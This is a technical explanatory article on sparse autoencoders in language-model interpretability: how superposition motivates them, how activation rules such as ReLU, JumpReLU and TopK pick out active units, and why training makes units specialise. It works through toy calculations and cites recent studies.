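# Why sparse autoencoder units respond selectively to concepts, and what their activation patterns show about language models

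## Sparse autoencoders and the neurons they are meant to explain

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites the long lists of numbers inside the language model as short lists of active units, chosen from thousands or even millions. Many of these units respond to something a person can name. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a report from the AI company Anthropic, describes one unit that activates on Arabic script and another that activates on DNA sequences written as strings of A, T, C and G. SAEs belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a model does from its internal computations.

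### Activation vectors and neurons

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model holds a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector. The vector has the same length for every token, and this length is its number of dimensions. Later layers receive only these numbers, not the text.

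Most language models are transformers, and a transformer layer has two main parts. The attention block moves information between tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block then works on each token separately, and its hidden units are the model's neurons. A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron fires when its output is clearly above zero.

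The language model that Bricken and colleagues studied had a single layer with 512 neurons, so each activation vector had 512 entries, one per neuron. Researchers also take activation vectors from the residual stream, the running total to which every block adds its output, but the entries there are not neurons. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that no operation in the residual stream singles out one axis over another, so there is little reason to expect any single entry to mean something.

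Researchers can try to explain a neuron by collecting the text on which it fires and looking for what the examples have in common. They have found neurons that detect French text or program code, but often the examples have no single concept in common. One neuron in the 512-neuron model fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. When it fires, researchers cannot tell which of the four is present without checking other neurons, and switching it off to change how the model handles Korean would also disturb its handling of citations. A neuron that responds to several unrelated concepts is called polysemantic, and one that responds to a single concept is called monosemantic.

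A model can also respond to a concept that no neuron seems to track. Bricken and colleagues looked for Arabic script among the 20 strongest examples for each neuron. They found one such example, from a neuron that had 18 English examples among its others. The neuron whose activity most resembled that of their Arabic-script unit responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

The same seemed true of larger models. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to have GPT-4 write a short explanation for each of the roughly 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. Only 5,203 of the explanations, under 2 percent, captured more than half of the variance in their neuron's activity.

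### Two hypotheses about how a model stores concepts

If concepts do not line up with neurons, they may line up with something else in the activation vector. Under the linear representation hypothesis, each concept has its own direction: a fixed pattern of numbers, one for each dimension. The activation vector is then approximately a weighted sum of these patterns,

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

where x is the activation vector, each d is the direction of one concept, and each a says how strongly that concept is present. For a token in a French article about football, the weights for "French" and "football" would be large and nearly all the others zero. A direction usually has sizeable entries for many neurons, and one neuron can take part in many directions.

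The hypothesis is convenient because it makes a concept easy to detect, by measuring how far x extends along d, and easy to manipulate, by adding or subtracting some of d. Barez and colleagues separate a strong version, in which directions are the best description of every concept, from a weak version, in which they are the best description of only some. Detecting and manipulating concepts successfully along single directions supports the weak version. The strong version has known counterexamples. For example, some models arrange days and months around a circle, which takes up two dimensions.

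The superposition hypothesis adds that a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions. A space of 512 dimensions can hold at most 512 directions at right angles to one another, so if a model stores more concepts than that, some of their directions must overlap. A measurement along one concept's direction then also picks up a little of every overlapping concept that is present, an effect known as interference.

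Interference between concepts that share neurons is tolerable because most concepts are absent from most text. Arabic script, for instance, made up 0.13 percent of the tokens in the training data of the 512-neuron model. In the simplest case, suppose a model stores two concepts in one number, which it sets to the strength of concept A minus the strength of concept B. Applying ReLU to the number gives the right strength for A whenever B is absent, and applying ReLU to its negative gives the right strength for B whenever A is absent. The readings are wrong only when both concepts occur together, which happens on one token in a million if each occurs independently on one token in a thousand. The nonlinearity is essential. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that any purely linear readout leaves at least half of the variance of each concept unexplained,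 however rare the two become.

Vectors with more dimensions can represent more concepts per dimension. According to results from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a signal from few measurements, the number of dimensions needed is roughly k·log(d/k), where d is the total number of concepts and k is the number present at once. The total can therefore be very large while the vector has fairly few dimensions, provided that k is small and the recovery method is good.

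Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons. When there are more directions than neurons, a typical neuron has to be part of several directions, so it will fire for several concepts. Superposition would also explain the neuron that responds to assorted foreign languages, because a passage is rarely in two of them at once and their directions can therefore overlap with little interference.

Both ideas remain hypotheses, and researchers now dispute the superposition hypothesis in particular. Barez and colleagues write that for large language models it "remains a hypothesis, not an established fact". One reason for doubt is that polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition. Suppose a model uses two neurons to represent two concepts, and the concepts' directions are at right angles to each other but tilted 45 degrees from the neurons' axes. Each neuron then responds to both concepts,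 even though there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

Training can also favour a polysemantic neuron for reasons unrelated to overlapping directions. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common situations, each followed by a different next token. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the model predicts that token perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires in two, making it polysemantic, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.7. The most direct challenge to the superposition explanation came in October 2026, when Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that ordinary and mostly fixable problems had made the neurons in the field's best-known examples look incoherent.

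Barez and colleagues observe that SAEs can find interpretable directions even in a model without superposition. But superposition is the main reason SAEs are designed with many more units than the activation vector has entries.

### The basic sparse autoencoder

To build an SAE, researchers run a finished language model over a large body of text, record the activation vectors at one layer and train the SAE on those vectors alone. The language model does not change, and nobody tells the SAE which concepts the text contains. The version that Bricken and colleagues used has an encoder, which computes how active each unit is:

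f(x) = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

and a decoder, which uses the active units to rebuild the original vector:

x̂ = W_d f(x) + b_d

The symbols have the following meanings.

- x is an activation vector with n entries, and x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of it.
- f(x) is a list of m numbers, the activations of the m units. ReLU acts on each entry separately, so none is negative and many can be exactly zero.
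- W_e is the encoder's weight matrix, with m rows and n columns. Each row belongs to one unit and works as a template: the better x matches it, the larger the unit's weighted sum.
- b_e holds one constant per unit. A negative constant means that x has to match the template by some margin before the unit becomes active.
- W_d is the decoder's weight matrix, with n rows and m columns. Each column, fixed at length 1, is the direction that one unit adds to the reconstruction when it is active. The full set of directions is the dictionary.
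- b_d is a baseline vector. The encoder subtracts it from x, and the decoder adds it back at the end.

Training adjusts the weights and constants to make the following loss as small as possible, on average, over all the recorded vectors:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₁

The first term is the squared error, the sum of the squared differences between x and its reconstruction. (Bricken and colleagues take the mean of the squares, which only changes the scale.) In the second term, ‖f(x)‖₁ is the L1 norm, here the sum of the unit activations, and λ is a number chosen in advance that sets the weight of this term. The squared error alone would allow hundreds of units to be active on every vector, so the L1 penalty discourages this by increasing the loss as the activations grow. Later designs use other activation rules, such as TopK, which keeps only the k largest values.

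In a toy case with n = 2 and m = 3, the three directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The encoder uses the same directions as its templates, and all the constants are zero. For an activation vector equal to twice the first direction, the three weighted sums are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU turns them into 2, 0 and 0, and the decoder rebuilds the vector exactly, so two dimensions can represent three concepts. If the first two concepts are present together, each at strength 2, the sums become 1, 1 and −2. The correct two units are active, but at half the strength they should have, because each concept's direction partly cancels the other's. The scheme therefore works well only when few concepts are present at a time.

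The toy case also shows why an SAE needs more units than dimensions. Older techniques such as principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, return at most as many directions as there are dimensions. If a model represents several thousand concepts in 512 dimensions, these techniques cannot give each concept its own direction. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 units on their 512-entry vectors, using about 8 billion vectors for each SAE, and concentrated on one with 4,096 units. Nobody knows the right number of units in advance, and the number chosen is not a count of the concepts in the model.

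Because the SAE has extra units, many different combinations of its 4,096 directions add up to the same 512 numbers. Favoring combinations with few active units narrows the choice. Finding the sparsest combination is computationally intractable in general, and the SAE's encoder only approximates it in a single step. Bricken and colleagues accepted the approximation because it scales to billions of vectors, and because they worried that a more powerful search might recover information that the language model cannot use. An MLP block does roughly the same computation as the encoder, a weighted sum followed by a ReLU, so the model can plausibly pick out the same information.

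### From visual neuroscience to language models

The idea of describing an input with a few active units is much older than language models. In 1990 Peter Földiák described a model network in which units that often fired together learned to inhibit one another, while each unit adjusted its own threshold so that it fired rarely. After training on random combinations of horizontal and vertical lines, the network had individual units that detected single lines. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field applied a related method, sparse coding, to patches of natural photographs. They minimised a reconstruction error plus a penalty on activity, as the SAE loss does. The resulting dictionary consisted largely of small oriented edges, much like the patterns that drive cells in the primary visual cortex.

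Sanjeev Arora and colleagues later applied sparse coding to word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words in a language system, and split the vector of an ambiguous word into its separate senses. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) traces the modern notion of superposition to this work and to a study of embeddings by Gabriel Goh. In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic showed that very small networks store more concepts than they have dimensions when the concepts are rare enough. This result prompted efforts to undo superposition in real models. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues reported results with SAEs on language models, as did Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

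A dictionary for photographs succeeds if it describes the photographs well, but a dictionary for a language model's activation vectors must do more. Researchers use it, as Shi and colleagues stress, to estimate how the model itself represents things, and a good reconstruction does not by itself show that the estimate is right.

### Two questions about selectivity

On any given token, most of an SAE's units are at zero. The rest form the active set, which differs between tokens in a line of Arabic and tokens in a string of DNA. In a finished SAE, the encoder's arithmetic explains this difference. Even an SAE with random weights would turn on different units for different inputs, but nobody would expect one of its units to stand for Arabic script. Why a unit comes to stand for one concept, when training supplies no labels and the loss has no term for concepts, is a separate question about what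 the loss rewards over billions of examples.

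## Why each input turns on a different small set of units

Whether a unit in a finished SAE becomes active depends on one number, the weighted sum that the encoder computes for it. This number is the unit's pre-activation:

z_i = w_i · (x − b_d) + b_i

Here w_i is the unit's template, b_d is the baseline and b_i is the unit's constant, or bias. The dot stands for the dot product, which multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the products. An activation rule then turns the pre-activation, z_i, into an activation. Under ReLU, the unit is active if z_i is above zero.

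The inputs for which z_i is zero form a flat boundary, which is a line if activation vectors have two dimensions and a hyperplane if they have 512. The unit is active for every input on one side and inactive on the other. The template sets the boundary's orientation, and the bias sets its distance from the baseline. Since each unit has its own boundary, thousands of units divide the space of activation vectors into a very large number of regions, each with its own active set. An Arabic token and a DNA token turn on different units because the language model gives them activation vectors in different regions.

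### Three directions in a plane

The toy SAE with three directions 120 degrees apart and all constants set to zero is small enough to map completely. The dot product of a direction with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −0.5.

| Input | Pre-activations | Active units | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| d₁ | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1 | d₁, exact |
| d₁ + d₂ | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 1 and 2 | half of the input |
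| d₁ + 0.4d₂ | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 1 | 0.8d₁ |
| d₁ + d₂ + d₃ | 0, 0, 0 | none | zero vector, exact |

Two equally strong concepts halve each other's activations, as before. If the second concept is much weaker than the first, as in the third row, the overlap outweighs it and its unit stays off. In the last row the three directions cancel, so the activation vector is the same as if no concept were present. The SAE reconstructs that vector perfectly but detects none of the three concepts, and no other encoder could detect them from it.

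Each unit is active for inputs within 90 degrees of its direction, so the three boundaries divide the plane into six 60-degree wedges, which alternate between one active unit and two. Three units could in principle form eight active sets, but the empty set occurs only at the centre, and the full set never occurs because the three pre-activations always add up to zero. If the biases are zero, doubling the length of an input doubles the activations but leaves the active set unchanged.

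### One affine map per region

Inside a region the list of active units is fixed, so the SAE does nothing there except multiply the input by a fixed matrix and add a fixed vector. Mathematicians call this an affine map. Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025), in *SplInterp*, write it out for ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK alike. In the notation used here, the map for an active set S is

x̂ = W_d P_S (W_e(x − b_d) + b_e) + b_d

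where P_S is a matrix that sets the entries of all units outside S to zero. Everything nonlinear about the SAE lies in the choice of S.

In the toy case, in the wedge where only unit 1 is active, the map projects the input onto the line through d₁. In the wedge where units 1 and 2 are both active, the map halves the input's component along the direction midway between d₁ and d₂ and multiplies the perpendicular component by 1.5.

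An SAE cannot learn each region separately because there are far too many possible active sets. If exactly 32 of 16,384 units are active at a time, there are more than 10⁹⁹ combinations, but training uses only billions of vectors, so almost none of the combinations occur in training. The SAE can still handle a new combination because all regions share the same dictionary.

Budd and colleagues compare SAEs with two other ways of dividing up a space. The k-means method splits the data into clusters and replaces every vector with the average of its cluster. A more accurate method also gives each cluster its own principal components, but then the third number in the code, for example, has unrelated meanings in different clusters. An SAE gives up some accuracy so that each unit adds the same direction wherever it is active. In a small test on 100 points from three clusters in a plane, TopK SAEs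 had a lower error than k-means but a higher one than k-means with one principal component per cluster, as the theory predicts.

### What a negative bias removes and what it costs

The overlaps in the toy case are negative, so a concept never turns on another concept's unit. In a real dictionary, many overlaps are slightly positive. Suppose directions A and B have a dot product of 0.2, and the templates again equal the directions. When concept A is present alone at strength 1, unit B has a pre-activation of 0.2 and fires although concept B is absent. A bias of −0.3 lowers the pre-activation to −0.1, so the unit stays off.

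The same bias also lowers unit B's activation when concept B is present. The activation is 0.7 at strength 1 and 1.7 at strength 2, and the unit does not fire at all at strength 0.25. Scaling up the template and the bias together can correct only one of these values. If the activation is right at strength 1, it is about 2.4 for a true strength of 2 and about 0.3 for a true strength of 0.5. The bias also does not keep unit B off when concept A is strong enough. At strength 2, concept A gives unit B a pre-activation of 0.1, so the unit fires again.

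*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) traces the problem to a single number, the threshold, which determines whether the unit fires and is also the zero point from which ReLU measures its strength. JumpReLU separates the two. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, define it with a threshold θ:

JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

With θ at 0.3 and no bias, unit B outputs 0 for the accidental 0.2 and 1 for a true strength of 1. It still misses concept B at strength 0.25 and still fires for concept A at strength 2. JumpReLU therefore corrects the strengths, but choosing θ still means trading false alarms against misses. JumpReLU also makes the SAE discontinuous. A ReLU unit's activation is near zero just after it crosses its boundary, while this unit's jumps to 0.3, so a tiny change in the input can visibly change the reconstruction.

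Biases also affect units that should be active together. Costa and Tolooshams (2026) show in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* that a bias can compensate for the average cross-talk between such units. In the three-direction case, a bias of +0.5 on every unit would raise the pre-activations for d₁ + d₂ to 1, 1 and −0.5, which gives the correct activations. But the first unit's activation for d₁ alone would then be 1.5 instead of 1, because its bias is fixed while the cross-talk it receives depends on which other units are active.

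Costa and Tolooshams measure the interaction between two units by multiplying the overlap of their directions, the share of inputs on which both are active, and the average product of their activations on those inputs. Two units whose directions overlap strongly therefore don't interfere with each other in the reconstruction if the activation rule never turns both on at once.

### Four activation rules

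Suppose an SAE has four units, and their pre-activations are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1 on input P and 0.6, 0.2, −0.1 and −0.4 on input Q. The four common rules select different units from these values, but under every rule an active unit's activation equals its pre-activation.

| Rule | A unit is active when its pre-activation is | Active on P | Active on Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | above 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2 |
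| JumpReLU | above the unit's own threshold (here 0.5 for all) | 1, 2, 3 | 1 |
| TopK | among the k largest on that input (here k = 2) | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| BatchTopK, in training | among the n × k largest in a batch of n inputs (here n = 2, k = 2) | 1, 2, 3 | 1 |

Under ReLU and JumpReLU, whether a unit fires depends only on its own pre-activation. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses JumpReLU and learns a separate threshold for each unit. The number of active units can vary freely from input to input, and researchers control its average only indirectly, through the training penalty. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows how this control can fail. When noise was added to the pre-activations, JumpReLU SAEs with a target L0 of 256 ended up at 122 and 203 at the two highest noise levels, because the noise pushed pre-activations below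 the thresholds faster than training could lower the thresholds.

TopK fixes the number instead. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, used it because k sets L0 directly. They also apply a ReLU as a safeguard, though the k largest pre-activations are almost always positive at reasonable values of k. The rule has a neat geometric meaning, which Budd and colleagues derive. Ranking units by pre-activation is the same as ranking them by

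‖(x − b_d) − w_i‖² − (2b_i + ‖w_i‖²)

from smallest to largest. TopK thus picks the k templates nearest to the input, after giving each template a fixed head start.

Because units compete for a limited number of places, a silent unit under TopK may match the input quite well. In the example, unit 3 is silent on P at 0.7 while unit 2 is active on Q at 0.2. Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, point out that the reconstruction error does not constrain the values that TopK discards. A unit can therefore still respond to a good deal of unrelated material below the cut-off. They added a penalty on the discarded values to SAEs for three image models. Their monosemanticity score, which measures how similar the images that activate a unit are to one another, rose in all 18 comparisons, by between 0.008 and 0.128, while reconstruction quality barely changed.

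BatchTopK fixes the average number of active units across a batch, so the number can vary between inputs. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduced the method on the grounds that some activation vectors contain more information than others. Its SAEs for GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B reconstructed activations better than TopK SAEs with the same average number of active units. The number of active units per input ranged from one to more than 80. It was typically very small for the marker that opens a text, where TopK would still use k units even though the activation vector contains little information.

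During training, the units that are active for an input therefore depend on the other inputs in its batch. If the other input in the example had pre-activations of 0.95, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.75 instead of Q's, P would keep only unit 1. In *Distribution-aware feature selection for SAEs*, Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues call this an "activation lottery", in which a few units with very high activations can displace weaker but more informative units.

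After training, Bussmann and colleagues replace the competition with one fixed threshold, which is the smallest surviving activation in each batch, averaged over many batches. For the two batches in the example, the threshold would be the average of 0.6 and 0.85, or 0.725, and P would always turn on units 1 and 2. A trained BatchTopK SAE is therefore used as a JumpReLU SAE with the same threshold for every unit. *Priors in Time* (2025) describes the difference from TopK in terms of constrained optimisation, where TopK has a separate multiplier for each input and BatchTopK has one for the whole batch.

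### What each rule assumes about the shape of a concept

A unit isolates a concept perfectly if it is active for every activation vector in which the concept is present and for no others. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that the activation rule therefore limits which concepts an SAE can find, because the rule determines what shapes the regions where units are active can have.

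ReLU units, JumpReLU units and, at inference, BatchTopK units each respond to a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Such a unit can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all others. A TopK unit without biases responds to a union of cones whose tips meet at the baseline, because moving an input directly away from the baseline scales all the pre-activations equally and doesn't change their ranking. TopK therefore suits concepts that differ in angle. Its fixed k also suits concepts that all occupy the same number of dimensions, whereas ReLU and JumpReLU can use more units for some concepts than for others.

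Hindupur and colleagues first tested these predictions on artificial data in which each concept was a cluster of points. Six clusters were spaced 60 degrees apart around a central point in a plane, at distances alternating between 1 and 3. Each near cluster lay inside the triangle formed by the three far ones, so any half-plane containing a near cluster also contained at least one far cluster.

The researchers scored units by F1, which combines precision (how often the concept is present when the unit is active) with recall (how often the unit is active when the concept is present). It equals 1 only when both are perfect. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs had units with an F1 of 1 for a far cluster, but their scores for a near cluster never exceeded 0.5. TopK units had mediocre average scores on both, although the best one captured the far cluster well. With many units active, TopK reconstructed the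 points almost perfectly, with the lowest error of all, but it did this by using two units as coordinate axes for the whole plane, which isolated none of the clusters.

The second experiment used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, which spread out in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions respectively. TopK explained 80 percent of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions, so no single small k worked for all five. ReLU and JumpReLU turned on more units for clusters with more dimensions.

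Hindupur and colleagues designed an SAE, SpaDE, to show that a different rule could avoid both problems. Each of its units has a prototype, a point in the space of activation vectors, and becomes active when the input is close to that point relative to the other prototypes. The activations always sum to 1, but the number of active units can vary. SpaDE had units with an F1 of 1 for both the near and the far cluster, and it adapted to the clusters' different dimensions.

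The other two experiments used real networks, though small or specialised ones. In a two-layer transformer trained on an artificial English-like grammar, the concepts were parts of speech. TopK needed a different k to describe each part of speech well, and ReLU and JumpReLU reached their best F1 scores at sparsity levels that varied by part of speech. SpaDE's best units had F1 scores of 1. In DINOv2, an image model, the concepts were ten kinds of object, and SpaDE again had the most selective units, with perfect scores for four of the ten.

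These experiments are strong evidence that a sparse autoencoder can reconstruct its input well yet fail to isolate concepts, and that the activation rule can cause this failure. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens in large language models, because nobody knows how many of the concepts in those models have the awkward shapes. The concepts in the experiments were also mutually exclusive, as Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge, while a token in a French article about football belongs to several concepts at once.

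Rajamanoharan and colleagues found little difference between rules on a larger model, Gemma 2 9B. Five people rated 405 units from JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs and judged the three types about equally interpretable. (Gated SAEs also separate whether a unit fires from how strongly it fires.) The two findings are compatible because rating the units an SAE has learned cannot reveal the concepts it has missed.

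### Few active units are not the same as rarely active units

All four rules can keep the active set small on each input. Selectivity also seems to call for something else, that each unit be active on few inputs. The two are linked only on average. L0 counts the active units on one input x, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues write as a sum over units:

L0(x) = Σᵢ H(zᵢ(x) − θᵢ)

where H is 1 if its argument is positive and 0 otherwise. Averaging over inputs turns each term of the sum into the share of inputs on which that unit is active, which is its firing rate. Hence

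mean L0 = sum of the firing rates of all units

and the average firing rate is the mean L0 divided by the number of units. An SAE with 16,384 units and a mean L0 of 116 has an average firing rate of 116/16,384, or about 0.7 percent.

The identity holds for every activation rule, and it implies that a low L0 makes units fire rarely only if there are many of them. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 2,048 units and k = 512, so its units fired on a quarter of all tokens on average. In their SAE with 16 million units, an average firing rate of even 0.1 percent would mean 16,000 active units per token.

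The average firing rate also doesn't determine how often any particular unit fires. In the SAE with a mean L0 of 116, ten units could fire on every input, leaving an average of 106 active units among the other 16,374. Those others would have an average firing rate of 0.65 percent, and the overall average would still be 0.7 percent. The overall average would be the same even if the same 116 units were always active and all the others never were. TopK with k = 116 also allows this, because it limits the number of active units on each input without requiring them to change from one input to the next. Only the reconstruction error penalizes it, because 116 fixed directions describe varied text badly.

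Real SAEs have a few such busy units. In the SAEs with about 131,000 units that Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained, fewer than 0.06 percent of units fired on more than 10 percent of tokens. That is at most about 79 units, but 79 units firing that often would make up at least eight of the fewer than 100 units active on an average token (the mean L0).

Frequently active units are therefore much rarer in a random sample of the dictionary than among the units active on a given token. If ten of 16,384 units are always active, a random pick from the dictionary has a 0.06 percent chance of being one of them, compared with nearly 9 percent for a random pick from an active set of 116. For this reason, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues warn in an update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that the average interpretability of randomly chosen units can mislead, and they explore weighting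 each unit by its firing rate.

Quite different texts can therefore activate many of the same units. In *LangFIR*, Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026) ran 100 sentences in each of five languages through Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and listed the SAE units that fired at least once in every sentence of a language. Nearly all of these units also fired in all 100 sequences of random tokens, and many appeared to respond to punctuation, whitespace or other patterns found in any text. Removing the units that also fired on random tokens typically left fewer than five per language. The strongest remaining units for Portuguese, German, Polish and Chinese barely responded to the other languages, while the strongest one for English was barely active even on English.

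## How training makes a unit specialise in one concept

Training can give an SAE unit a template that matches Arabic script rather than a blend of Arabic script and DNA, even though the loss has no term for concepts. Specialised units usually give a lower loss than blended ones because most concepts tend to occur separately.

### What a blended unit costs

Suppose concepts A and B have perpendicular directions of length 1, each concept is either absent or present at strength 1, and the L1 weight λ is 0.2. A dedicated unit points in the direction of A or B, while a halfway unit points at 45 degrees to both.

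When a single unit is active, the loss depends on its activation f and on p, the length of the input's projection onto the unit's direction:

loss = (‖x‖² − p²) + (p − f)² + λf

The difference ‖x‖² − p² comes from the part of the input at right angles to the unit's direction, which the unit cannot rebuild at any activation. The remaining terms are smallest when f = p − λ/2, and the loss is then

‖x‖² − p² + λp − λ²/4

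Two dedicated units do not affect each other, so their total loss, with the best activation on every input, is the sum of their individual losses.

| Input | Active units | p | Best activation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | one dedicated | 1 | 0.9 | 0 + 0.2 − 0.01 = 0.19 |
| A alone | halfway | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.5 + 0.14 − 0.01 = 0.63 |
| A and B | two dedicated | 1 each | 0.9 each | 2 × 0.19 = 0.38 |
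| A and B | halfway | 1.41 | 1.31 | 0 + 0.28 − 0.01 = 0.27 |

The halfway unit does badly on a single concept because it can only add A and B in equal amounts. When both concepts are present, it does well because one activation of 1.31 has a smaller penalty than two of 0.9, much as the diagonal of a square is shorter than two of its sides combined.

Let q be the share of inputs with both concepts, among those with at least one. The two dictionaries have the same average loss when

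0.19(1 − q) + 0.38q = 0.63(1 − q) + 0.27q

which gives a q of about 0.80. Two dedicated units therefore beat a lone halfway unit until about 80 percent of the inputs holding either concept hold both.

This comparison gives the dedicated option an extra unit, but specialising lowers the loss even when only one unit is available. If A and B are equally common and never occur together, a unit dedicated to A has a loss of 0.19 on A and 1 on B, or 0.595 on average, against 0.63 for the halfway unit. Without the L1 penalty, both would average 0.5. The on-off neuron in the earlier example had a lower loss when it responded to two situations, but that loss measured next-token prediction. Bricken and colleagues note that the squared error used for SAEs avoids this incentive to respond to both.

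### When concepts occur together

Dedicated units stop being exactly optimal long before the 80 percent mark. In the best pair of units, each tilts towards the other by a little over 1 degree if a tenth of the inputs contain both concepts, and by about 8 degrees if half do. A unit therefore becomes gradually less selective as its concept occurs more often with others.

A wider dictionary can keep both dedicated units and add the halfway unit. The extra unit reduces the loss by about 0.11 on every input that holds both concepts. Giving a unit to a concept that has none reduces the loss by 0.81, from 1 to 0.19, on each input with that concept. The combination is the better use of a spare unit only if it occurs at least about 7.5 times as often as the missing concept. As a dictionary grows and the common concepts all have units, frequent combinations become more likely to meet that condition.

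If B never occurs without A, training favours a dictionary with one unit for A and another halfway between A and B over one with separate units for A and B, however rarely B occurs. This incentive leads to absorption, in which a general unit does not activate on cases that a more specific unit covers instead.

TopK has no penalty, so only its limit k can discourage blending. With k = 1, the dedicated pair rebuilds either concept perfectly on its own but drops one when both occur, which gives an error of 1. The halfway unit has an error of 0.5 on a single concept and 0 when both occur. The dedicated pair therefore has the lower average error only if fewer than a third of the inputs contain both concepts. With k = 2, the dedicated pair rebuilds every input perfectly, but so does any pair of directions with A and B between them. So selective units no longer give a lower loss, which helps explain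 how the TopK SAEs of Hindupur and colleagues could use two units as coordinate axes for a whole plane.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) states the general principle. When several units are active on every input, rotating their directions can leave the reconstruction unchanged, so the individual directions need not mean anything. If inputs instead tend to activate one unit at a time, most rotations make the code less sparse, and the sparsity penalty rules them out. A reconstruction loss cannot reliably separate two concepts that always occur together.

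The results above concern the lowest possible loss, which training may not reach. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 200 SAEs with an L1 penalty on artificial vectors with 64 entries, built from 256 known concepts. Each vector contained about four to eight concepts on average, depending on the setting, and in most settings some concepts occurred only when a particular other concept was present. None of the SAEs recovered all 256 concepts, and none had a unit that met the definition of a merger of two concepts, although merging gives the lowest loss in the two-concept case.

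The SAEs still reconstructed their inputs almost perfectly, but their codes were 10 to 28 times denser than the true ones. The median cosine similarity between a concept and its closest unit was only 0.47 to 0.73, depending on the setting. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.) Plascencia doubled the length of training in one setting, and the result hardly changed.

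### How firing on fewer inputs focuses a unit

Training adjusts the weights by gradient descent, which changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. For a ReLU unit that is active on input x, and ignoring the constraint that its direction has length 1, the changes are proportional to

- (2 d_i · r − λ)(x − b_d) for the template w_i
- 2 f_i r for the direction d_i

where r = x − x̂ is the residual, the part of the input that the SAE has not rebuilt. If the unit is inactive, both changes are zero. A unit learns only from inputs on which it fires.

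When an input activates a unit, training moves the unit's template towards that input if the residual still extends far enough along the unit's direction, and away from it otherwise. Over time, the template becomes roughly a weighted average of the inputs that activate the unit. Whatever these inputs have in common accumulates in the template, while the rest tends to cancel out.

Firing on fewer inputs can therefore make the average much cleaner. Suppose concept A is present in 1 percent of inputs and a unit fires on all of those. If the unit is active on half of all inputs, only 2 percent of the inputs that train it contain A. If it is active on 2 percent of all inputs, half of the inputs that train it contain A. A template that matches A better also makes the unit fire more strongly on A than on other inputs, so a higher threshold can then exclude more of the others.

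The residual also makes units less likely to duplicate one another. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* that once one unit represents a concept, the residual no longer contains it. Moving another unit towards the same direction would then barely reduce the reconstruction error.

Rare concepts are harder to learn because their units get fewer useful inputs. A concept present on one token in 100,000 gives its unit a thousand times fewer useful inputs than one present on one token in 100. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) compensate for this by rescaling the updates according to how often units are expected to be active. They prove that rare and common concepts then have the same local learning rate.

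The BeFOND model was trained on about 6 million tokens and was as good at detecting labelled concepts with single units as Gemma Scope SAEs, which were trained on 8 billion. The rescaling may not be the only reason, because BeFOND also replaces the one-step encoder with a procedure that refines the activations for each input over several steps.

### Why the L1 penalty shrinks activations

In the two-concept calculation, a dedicated unit's best activation is 0.9 although the concept's strength is 1. This effect is called shrinkage. Lowering an activation slightly below its correct value reduces the penalty more than it increases the squared error, so the best activation is always below the correct value, here by λ/2. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) traces the effect to Robert Tibshirani's 1996 work on L1 penalties and credits Wright and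 Sharkey with identifying it in SAEs.

As with a negative bias, the shortfall is not proportional to the concept's strength, so no single scaling factor can correct it. A concept with a strength below 0.1 does not activate its unit at all. The directions also need a fixed length here, because otherwise the SAE could halve every activation and double the length of every direction, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

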